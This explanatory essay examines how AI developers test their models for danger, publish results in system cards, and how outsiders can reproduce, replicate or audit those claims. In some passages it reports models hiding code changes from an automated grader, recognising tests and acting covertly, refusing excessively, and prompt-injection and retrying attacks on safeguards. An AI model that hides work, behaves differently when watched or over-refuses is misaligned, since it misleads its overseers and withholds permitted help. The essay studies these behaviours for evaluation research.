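# Verification and reliability of developer-run AI safety evaluations

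## What developers test, what they publish and what it means to check it

Companies that build large AI models test them for danger before release and publish many of the results. A *developer-run evaluation*, or first-party evaluation, is a test that a company runs on its own model. A *third-party evaluation* is one that an outside body runs. People choosing an AI system typically rely on a mixture of the two, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

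Many of these tests are *safety benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each measures a dangerous ability, an unwanted tendency or the strength of a safeguard. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, designers make benchmarks easy to repeat and usually automate them so that they can compare models.

The developer publishes its results with the model in a report called a *system card* (some companies call it a model card). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers seven areas, from biological weapons and hacking to the model's honesty and its performance at office work. Most people who come across a safety result probably do so in a shorter text based on the system card, such as an executive summary,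 a plain-language digest on the company's website or a launch announcement.

### Ability, tendency and safeguard

A test of dangerous ability measures what a model can do when someone tries to use it for harm, so a high score is a cause for concern. Anthropic, for instance, tests whether a model could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. For some ability tests, the company uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

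Tests of unwanted tendencies measure what a model does of its own accord, such as lying, flattering, or reporting unfinished work as done. Readers need to know what the testers counted to interpret a percentage, because a high score is good on some of these tests and bad on others. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) describes running about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and having another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, with a lower score being better. In another test, Anthropic gave the model records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader, and asked it to summarise the work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time, and a higher score is better on this test.

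A safeguard test measures how well a model's defences work. One common form is the refusal test, in which testers send harmful requests and count how often the model declines. Another tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attackers allowed 15 tries succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against its successor, Haiku 5.5.

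Refusal is a trained tendency that also serves as a safeguard, but it is only one layer of defence. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests on Fable 5.1 without the real-time monitoring used in the finished product, so the scores measure the model's own behaviour and may understate the protection of the whole system.

In all these tests, careless work makes the model look safer. Poor prompting lowers its score on an ability test, and clumsy attacks raise its score on a refusal test. The model will also look honest in a tendency test if the scenarios never give it a reason to lie.

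### From 500 requests to one sentence

Suppose a developer sends its new model 500 harmful requests, the model refuses 495 of them, and the developer publishes the claim that it "refuses 99% of harmful requests". The arithmetic is right, but the claim also depends on the developer's choices about how to test the model and report the results. Real system cards show how much each of these choices can affect such a claim.

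A developer first chooses which topics and languages to test, and whether each request is a single message or a long conversation. The format can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's child-safety tests of Fable 5.1 with no added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of harmful single messages, but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user pursued a harmful aim over several turns. Anthropic grades the two formats differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a company that tested only single messages would have missed the weaker result.

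*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. In a refusal test, it means how hard they try to get the harmful answer. For hacking requests, Anthropic tests the model with an AI attacker that can make up to 400 calls, see when the safeguards have blocked it, and return to an earlier point to try another approach. Sending each of 500 requests once, in plain words, is much weaker elicitation and doesn't test what happens when someone who really wants the answer keeps trying.

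To run the test, the company fixes a version of the model and its settings. One setting is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user types anything. On Anthropic's main set of harmful single messages, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API (the service that other companies build on) with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on the consumer site claude.ai, which has one. At those rates, 500 requests would produce about 27 failures through the API and about two on claude.ai. If the invented developer measured its 99% on a consumer app, its business customers can't learn much from that figure.

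A grader, often another AI model, must also decide which answers count as refusals. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection, then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading, which the company describes as deliberately conservative, flagged many answers that discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. A laxer rule would have raised the score without any change in the model. Outside testers must also choose how to score refusals. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of ability scores for Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some questions to a weaker model. One set included the weaker model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

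Summarising turns the marked answers into a single rate, which hides where the failures fall. Suppose that 20 of the 500 requests concern biological weapons and that all five failures are among them. The overall rate is still 99%, but the rate on biological weapons is 75%. Anthropic gives this kind of detail when it traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, to requests about illegal substances.

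Suppose a developer reports that its model "refuses 99% of harmful requests" without describing the test conditions. In the test, one version of the model, under one set of instructions, refused 495 of 500 requests. The developer chose both the requests and the grader that judged the responses. The claim sounds as if it covers all future harmful requests, including those from people who rephrase and retry. The test supports that reading only if the 500 requests resemble the ones people will send.

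Published wording loosens in a similar way. In the executive summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "maintained high harmless response rates". In the later Fable 5.1 card, it put the Opus 5 rate at 96.34% on an updated version of the test with no system prompt, which means that roughly one harmful message in 27 drew an answer that the strict grader marked as harmful. Whether that rate is "high" depends on what those answers contained. In a launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic is less precise still. It credits Fable with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and gives them as the reason it can offer the model to all users. I would not call either statement false. Outsiders can see what the shorter versions leave out only because Anthropic prints the conditions in the body of its cards.

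The company's last step is to decide whether to release the model, which it can't do from the refusal rate alone. Five failures in 500 matter far more if the model can help to build a weapon than if it knows nothing dangerous, so the company has to use judgement in weighing the safeguard score alongside the ability scores. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to build a novel weapon. When a helpful-only variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, the company classed the result as inconclusive. It was judging its own product, though its reasons were fair: the test appeared saturated (models had outgrown it) and used simulated people as targets.

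In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that such assessments come down to "vibes" because the company gathers data, sees the numbers rise, and then decides whether the model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz wants to know in advance what number would count as crossing it, but grants that the method has mostly led to good decisions.

### Why developers do most of the testing

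Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. This is practical for a company because it has the model first, and outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic never released it to the public.

Secrecy is another reason. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. Some tests are also hard for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment or expertise for this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods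 rather than repeat the work.

Releases also come quickly. Anthropic released five models between 1 September and 9 November 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. Trajectory Labs, one of several outside firms that tested Fable 5.1, spent roughly 74 hours attacking the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which are covered in part of one section of its card.

Under this arrangement, the company that profits from a release chooses the test, marks it and describes the outcome. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and they describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They add that even a completely honest team, if it is close-knit, can miss risks that a sceptical outsider would notice.

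Developers do publish results that embarrass them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in agent tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. This is evidence against the most cynical view of self-testing, but it is weaker evidence about results left out of the card, which readers cannot count.

### Reproduction, replication and audit

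*Verification* is any independent check that a published claim is true. It has no settled rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* found in 2024 that evaluations differed substantially in methods, purpose and terminology. In 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out refusal testing and the interpretation of results, the two points on which the 99% claim needs guidance.

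*Reproduction* means running the same test again with the same materials and settings. To reproduce the 99% result, an outsider would need the 500 requests, the same version of the model, the system prompt and the grading rule. If the second run gives 470 refusals instead of 495, something is wrong with the original, perhaps a bug, a lucky run, a miscopied figure or a setting that the company forgot to mention. But reproduction repeats any flaws in the materials, such as requests that are too easy or a grader that is too lenient. If the company had trained its model on the 500 requests, a second run would still give 99%, even if the model did worse on requests it hadn't seen.

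*Replication* means testing the same claim with new materials or a different method. The outsider might write 500 new requests, hold long conversations with the model, or have people mark the answers. If the model refuses only 410 of the new requests, the broad claim is doubtful even if the company counted its own 495 refusals correctly. But it is hard to know why the numbers differ. Harder requests would lower the rate even if the first test had no faults, and the public product may have changed since the company tested it. Replication also cannot show how the company arrived at its number, including whether it tried a single set of requests or tried six and published the best.

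An *audit* is an independent examination of a developer's claims, records and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information, so it can find those other five sets. With access to logs and staff, an auditor could also learn that the company loosened its grading rule after seeing the first results, or tested a different version from the one it released. The criteria largely determine what an audit misses. If they cover only whether the published figure matches the company's files, the auditor will confirm 495 out of 500 without checking whether the requests were a good test. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures, and they include new testing in an audit as well as record checks.

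The files could be false or incomplete. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose grading audits by *assurance level*, a measure of how much confidence an audit supports and how far it relies on the developer's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

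## How a safety score can be wrong

The hypothetical developer that reported a 99% refusal rate could have recorded all 500 answers honestly and still published a misleading figure. Readers can estimate the size of some possible errors from numbers in a system card. Other errors depend on what the developer did during testing, which outsiders often can't see.

### Chance

The 500 requests are a sample of the harmful requests that people might send, and another 500 of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval works well for rates close to 100%. Its limits are

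(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. For 495 refusals out of 500, the limits are about 97.7% and 99.6%. The model might therefore answer one harmful request in 43, or only one in 230.

Chance can make a score too high or too low, and the error tends to be larger when the score is based on few requests. If a model refuses 15 of 20 requests about biological weapons, its refusal rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%.

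A model with a perfect score can also fail. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a model that refused all 500 test requests could still fail 0.6% of the time, giving 6,000 harmful answers in a million requests. Very small samples rule out much less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found no independent verification in a pilot sample of ten research papers, but the Wilson interval still allowed a rate of up to 27.8%.

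These calculations assume that the developer drew its requests at random from those its claim covers. Few benchmark designers do this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Similar requests also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 500 requests are 50 ideas, each worded ten ways, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides 500 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 91 independent requests. The interval around 99% widens to roughly 94.2% to 99.8%.

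### Grading errors

A grader can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly passes. If the developer knows both, it can correct the observed failure rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader misses a quarter of failures and raises no false alarms (a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 1). An observed failure rate of 1% then means a true rate of about 1.33%, so the model looks slightly safer than it is.

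False alarms raise the measured failure rate, and when real failures are rare, they can account for much or all of it. A grader that catches every failure but wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 200 would turn a true rate of about 0.5% into an observed 1%. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, the whole 1% could be false alarms.

Sensitivity is hard to measure. In the example of the grader that misses a quarter of failures, the 495 answers it passed would include fewer than two failures. Someone who reread 100 of those answers would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding one. The developer could instead test the grader on answers that people have already judged harmful, but these need to resemble the tested model's own failures. This resemblance is especially important when the grader and the model are closely related. For example, Anthropic tests political even-handedness by giving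 Claude 1,350 pairs of requests and having another Claude model grade the answers. If the two models share a blind spot, the grader could miss the faults the test is meant to find.

Changing the grader and the questions can greatly change a safety score. In April 2025, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared a new model with an older one, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The next month, Google published new results for the same pair after refining its automated grader and updating its questions. The new model's reduction in text-safety violations grew from 3.6 to 7.0 percentage points, while its reduction for image inputs shrank from 4.2 to 0.8. Its gain in following instructions safely fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google warned readers not to compare the two sets of results directly. Because Google changed the grader and the questions together, readers can't tell how much each contributed.

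### Repeated attempts

People who want a harmful answer can ask again. If each request has an independent 1% chance of failing on every try, the chance that it fails at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. But if five of the 500 requests always fail and the other 495 never do, ten tries still produce failures on only 1% of requests. Running the test once can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to run each request several times.

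In practice, repeated tries can be far from independent. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to find inputs that would crash a set of test programs. With the same prompt each time, the model solved 26% of the tasks in one try, 32% in ten and still 32% in twenty. If each try had an independent 26% chance of solving any given task, ten tries would have solved about 95%. These figures don't cover a person who learns from each refusal and changes approach, which could work much better than repetition.

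### Weak elicitation

Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies often understated their models' dangerous abilities through weak elicitation. The report called its examples "cherry-picked" because companies disclosed too little for a systematic analysis. The models are now old, but the examples are still useful because they at least partly separate a model's ability from the tester's skill.

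The best-documented example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of security benchmarks that Meta published in 2024. Meta gave each model a program's source code and asked for one answer, with no written reasoning and no tools. The models scored poorly, and Meta concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

Glazunov and Brand ran two of the tests again with a system called Naptime. It lets a model reason at length, browse the code, run its own scripts, use a debugger and check whether an attack worked. In the buffer-overflow test, the model has to exploit a program by giving it more data than it can safely hold. In the memory-corruption test, it has to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows:

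| Method | Tries | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta's prompt | 1 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt | 10 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt | 20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 10 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Naptime | 20 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Meta had given the model a buffer-overflow score of 0.05, and the new method raised it twentyfold, to 1.00. Tools and room to reason accounted for most of the improvement on the first attempt. On memory corruption, they helped only a little until the model was also allowed several attempts.

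The memory-corruption column comes from a corrected test. Naptime originally scored 0.76 in twenty tries, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs would crash if given an unexpected character, which was much easier than the intended solution. When they removed this shortcut, the score fell to 0.55. The original test therefore had faults that skewed scores in both directions.

A single sentence in the prompt could also change the score. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 on buffer overflows with Naptime and twenty tries. When the testers added an instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability, the score rose to 0.72.

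Stein-Perlman concluded that the models did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but that Meta's test could not have shown this. Glazunov and Brand likewise thought that models needed to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work. They retested models from OpenAI and Google, so their results don't show how much Meta's own models would have gained. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman noted that Meta's next report listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

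The evidence from RE-Bench is harder to interpret. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, built this benchmark from seven research-engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. Anthropic reported 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a modified set of four tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic scored the previous model at 0.21, but METR had got 0.51 from it. If METR's better elicitation explains the gap between those two scores, it raised the score by about ten times as much as switching to the newer model did.

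Anthropic described the improvement between its two models as "within the noise". It also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed. Stein-Perlman thought weaker elicitation probably explained the gap, but conceded that METR's way of reporting scores seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it.

That concession matters because a new way of combining attempts multiplied a Google DeepMind score by almost five. According to Stein-Perlman, the company first reported 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, then changed this to about 0.72 after giving the model credit for multiple attempts. In the corrected model card, Google gives 0.73 and says it recalculated the result "using METR's methodology". The card still lists the model's average performance as roughly 10–30% of a human expert's. If METR used the same method for its 0.51,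 the scoring rule may explain some or all of Anthropic's apparent shortfall.

A model's average score and its best score over several attempts can both be accurate. The average shows how well the model usually does, and the best score shows what someone could get by trying repeatedly. Stein-Perlman prefers multiple attempts for tests of dangerous ability because real users can often choose among outputs. Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 30 attempts on many of its hacking tasks, though its practice varied from test to test. A score is hard to use without the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

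Much of this evidence is now out of date because models have improved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's records, gives success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are pass-or-fail results, so they can't be compared with the 2025 scores to measure progress. Anthropic does not list RE-Bench among the AI research tests in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models have also become better at hacking. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes AI systems finding real flaws in production software. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, finalists' systems detected 86% of planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier.

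Some companies have also begun to base their safety claims on safeguards, as Stein-Perlman described in an August 2025 follow-up. When a company already assumes that its model has a dangerous ability, underestimating that ability does less harm, and testing the safeguards with weak attacks becomes the more serious problem.

### Leaked questions and selective reporting

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, directly or through closely related material. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith. A developer can also adapt its model to a benchmark without training on the questions by repeatedly keeping whichever changes improve the score.

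On a refusal test, leaked requests usually make the model look safer. Suppose 300 of the 500 requests have leaked and the model has learned to refuse all of them, but it refuses only 195 of the other 200. It scores 99% overall but 97.5% on the requests that have not leaked. On an ability test, leaked answers make the model look more capable and so more dangerous. The main defence is to withhold some questions from the development team. For the safety tests that inform its release decisions, Google gives the developers high-level findings but not the prompts.

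Selective reporting can raise a score even if every individual run is sound. For example, a model with a true refusal rate of 98% on harmful requests has about a 6.5% chance of refusing at least 99% of the requests in a random set of 500. If the developer tests the model on six such sets and publishes only the best result, the chance of reporting 99% or more rises to about one in three. The published confidence interval would not show that the developer had run the other five sets.

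Leaving out a condition or a warning can also mislead. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from ordinary ability tests. Google's PaLM model often did worse when asked to reason step by step, a technique that improves most models, so readers who relied on the press release would have overrated PaLM. The article cautions that claims can be exaggerated without deliberate deception. Stein-Perlman gives an example from safety reports. In its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, valid for ruling out dangerous ability, because models had become too capable for it. Anthropic's Claude 4 report described its models as below the threshold without repeating that warning.

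Developers can keep themselves from choosing a threshold to suit their results by setting it before the test. Anthropic did this for a trial in which people spent up to 12 hours drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. It specified that an average score of 80% among those using the model would indicate a dangerous level of help. The two groups that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 50% and 57%, although one participant scored 91%. Readers can still disagree with the 80% threshold.

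### Testing a different version

Developers keep training a model while they test it, so a result may describe a version the public never receives. Anthropic ran those weapons-planning trials on "various model snapshots", meaning intermediate versions. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a commentary on the release, points out that these snapshots differed from the released model. The tests could therefore overstate or understate the released model's risk, since later training might strengthen refusals, add dangerous skills or do both.

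When Google assessed the May 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it relied heavily on test results from the March version. It reasoned that the March version had stayed below the warning thresholds for most dangers, and that those thresholds were set well below the danger levels. The March version had not stayed below the threshold for hacking, so Google repeated some of the hacking tests. The new version solved 13 of 28 medium tasks, up from 11, and four of 12 hard ones, the same number as before. These small changes fit Google's reasoning, but it did not repeat the tests for weapons, AI research or deception. Readers also have to trust that a developer has named the right version, since proving which model it tested is a separate technical problem.

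### Models that recognise a test

Even the right version of a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, meaning a detectable ability, without implying consciousness.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if transcripts came from tests or from real use. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average probability above 83% that a transcript came from a test. A model that called everything a test would do the same, so the paper also measured how well each model separated the two kinds of transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The leading closed models also did well above chance. Judging a finished transcript on request is easier than noticing a test unprompted, so these results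 are better evidence of what models can recognise than of what they usually do.

Developers can also count how often a model mentions during a task that it might be in a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found such remarks in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. (Alignment tests look for behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended.) If recognising the test affected the model's behaviour only in those transcripts, it could hide failures in at most about 9% of cases. The share could be higher because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

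It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation. Schoen and colleagues added such thoughts to a model's written reasoning or removed them, and found that this changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed between models in both size and direction. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to its safety score.

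Training can make safety scores less reliable if it also makes models better at recognising tests. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research that reduced models' covert behaviour but also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. This was sensible, since good results could have meant that the model was well behaved or only that it had recognised the test.

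### Measuring the wrong thing

A developer could avoid all these errors and still draw the wrong conclusion from its score. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test result supports a claim about what the tester wants to measure, called the *construct*. The construct may be an abstract quality such as harmlessness, which nobody can measure as directly as height.

*Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same quality give related results, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. *Discriminant validity* means that a test distinguishes that quality from others. For the 99% refusal claim, a researcher could check whether models that score well also resist misuse in long conversations. To check discriminant validity, the researcher would also need to include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would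 score 100%. This is a practical concern, since Google listed excessive refusals among the main safety limitations of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In a review of articles on benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. Of the 78.2% that defined the quality they were testing, almost half used a contested definition. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a quality that is hard to define. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

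The review covered papers from leading academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it doesn't show how often companies' private tests have the same faults. One reviewer coded most of the articles, and agreement was only moderate on the sample that two people checked. But its central recommendation, that designers should justify each step from the abstract quality to the tasks, the scoring and the final claim, applies equally to system cards. Designers should also study the failures. Navaie argues that the 0.1% of cases a model fails can be more informative than its 99.9% score, since a safety claim has to rule out those cases.

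Validity can also depend on whether a score is high or low. Google tests models with multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, assuming that a dangerous model would need to answer them, although answering them would not be enough to cause harm. A low score is therefore reassuring if the test elicits the model's abilities well, but a high score leaves it unclear whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet concluded that it could not yet meaningfully help novices make biological threats. Stein-Perlman criticised the report for not explaining how OpenAI reached that conclusion despite the scores. The conclusion may have been right, because practical laboratory work requires more than written knowledge, but OpenAI needed to say what evidence supported it and what result would have changed it.

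When models outgrow such tests, developers have to find other evidence, which may also have validity problems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help assess whether its models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited METR's own research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. The review also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate the work. Even an accurate survey about full automation would not rule out that earlier danger.

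## Repeating the developer's test

An outsider who repeats a developer's test can catch some of these faults. But a different score is hard to interpret unless the outsider has closely recreated the original test, and developers seldom publish enough detail for that.

### What a rerun needs

To repeat the invented test in which a model refused 495 of 500 harmful requests, an outside laboratory first needs the exact version of the model. One product name may cover several versions, and different sources may label the same model differently. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a study of published test results, gives the example of a model that appears as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The laboratory must also know which safeguards the developer left on, since a filter outside the model can block requests that the model would have answered.

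A laboratory repeating the test also needs the exact words that the model received, including the system prompt and any instructions about the form of the answer. The form of the answer alone can change a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI reported a score of 59% for both o3 and the older o1 when the models had to choose the one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had both models pick out every correct answer, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The lower scores don't prove the 59% wrong, because the formats differ and so, slightly, do the questions. But a laboratory that reran OpenAI's version would probably have found the same tie and missed o3's improvement over o1.

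The laboratory also needs the sampling settings. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It gives each candidate token a score s, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*. At a low temperature the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, and at a higher one it picks less likely tokens more often. A model that reliably refuses a request at a temperature of 0.1 might sometimes answer it at 1. The maximum answer length matters too, because a tight limit can cut a model off before it finishes reasoning or reaches the harmful part.

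If the model could use tools, such as a web browser, the laboratory needs the same tools and *scaffolding*, the software that connects them to the model. It also needs the same limits on time, tokens and attempts, and the same rule for combining several attempts into one score. The Naptime experiments showed that these can change a score substantially, so a rerun that gets them wrong may reveal nothing about the original.

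To repeat the grading, the laboratory also needs any human graders' instructions and a description of their expertise. For an AI grader, it needs the model's version and prompt, details of any special training, and the number of times the model graded each answer.

Finally, the laboratory needs the raw records, including every request, the full answer and its grade. With only the total score, it can't tell whether the same requests failed both times or whether the two graders disagreed about similar answers. Tests of agents, which take many actions in a row, need fuller records. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scored four sets of agent records on how well they would let someone reconstruct a decision, including what the agent did, what it had permission to do and what the monitoring system saw. Although the records looked alike, their scores ran from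 0.458 to 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1. None held enough information to replay a decision under changed conditions. This small, single-author demonstration used existing records, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Researchers have proposed several standards for disclosing these details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up one of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, most with a minimum and a higher bar for full credit. A developer meets the minimum for elicitation by listing its prompting and sampling methods, tools and scaffolding. For full credit, it must describe them in detail, give the temperature and the limits on time or tokens, and print example prompts if it can. A developer that uses an AI grader must name the underlying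 model and say whether anyone compared the grader's marks with those of human experts or another grader.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of a test and refers readers to guidance on each type of test for the technical details. It recommends that evaluators report who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

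*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the Evaluation Cards study, proposes a form short enough that developers might fill it in. Each line gives a benchmark, the metric, the score and the prompting method. When the researchers filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they had to leave the metric blank for six of 11 ability scores and had no safety results to enter.

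| Information | STREAM | Audit Cards | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, and whether it matches the released one | What the test covered, such as the model alone or the model with scaffolding | Name of the model |
| Active safeguards | Yes | Yes, as part of access | No separate field |
| Prompts | Description, with examples for full credit | General account of the set-up | Method for each score, with prompts available |
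| Temperature and limits | Yes, for full credit | Computing power and time available | No separate field |
| Grader | Rubric, process and agreement between graders | How to interpret the scores | Metric for each score |
| Testers' selection and pay | No | Yes | No |
| Way to challenge a result | No | Contact details and a route for corrections | Form, responsible team and timetable |

For someone planning a rerun, STREAM is the most useful of these, though it covers only one area of risk. EvalCards would help a reader compare models, but a laboratory repeating the test would not know the sampling temperature unless the developer added it in a footnote. Government bodies ask for similar information in more general terms. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian ministry ISED, recommends stating what the evaluation is for and documenting its metrics, data and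 procedures.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they picked because they were among the most detailed available. All three reports predate the standard, so the companies weren't trying to meet it. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full. None gave full details of elicitation, an example question, or a concrete statement of what result would overturn its conclusions.

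No single report came close to combining the best practices of all three. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one biology test, but only eight of 22 for another. Google met at most five of 19 for any test. All three companies used some version of the virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Developers could fix much of this with little effort, since they can copy facts such as the number of questions from the benchmark's paper.

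### How much the public record contains

For the Evaluation Cards study, Reuel and colleagues collected results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions. They matched different names for the same model or benchmark and recorded which settings were reported with each score. On 4 June 2026, their collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

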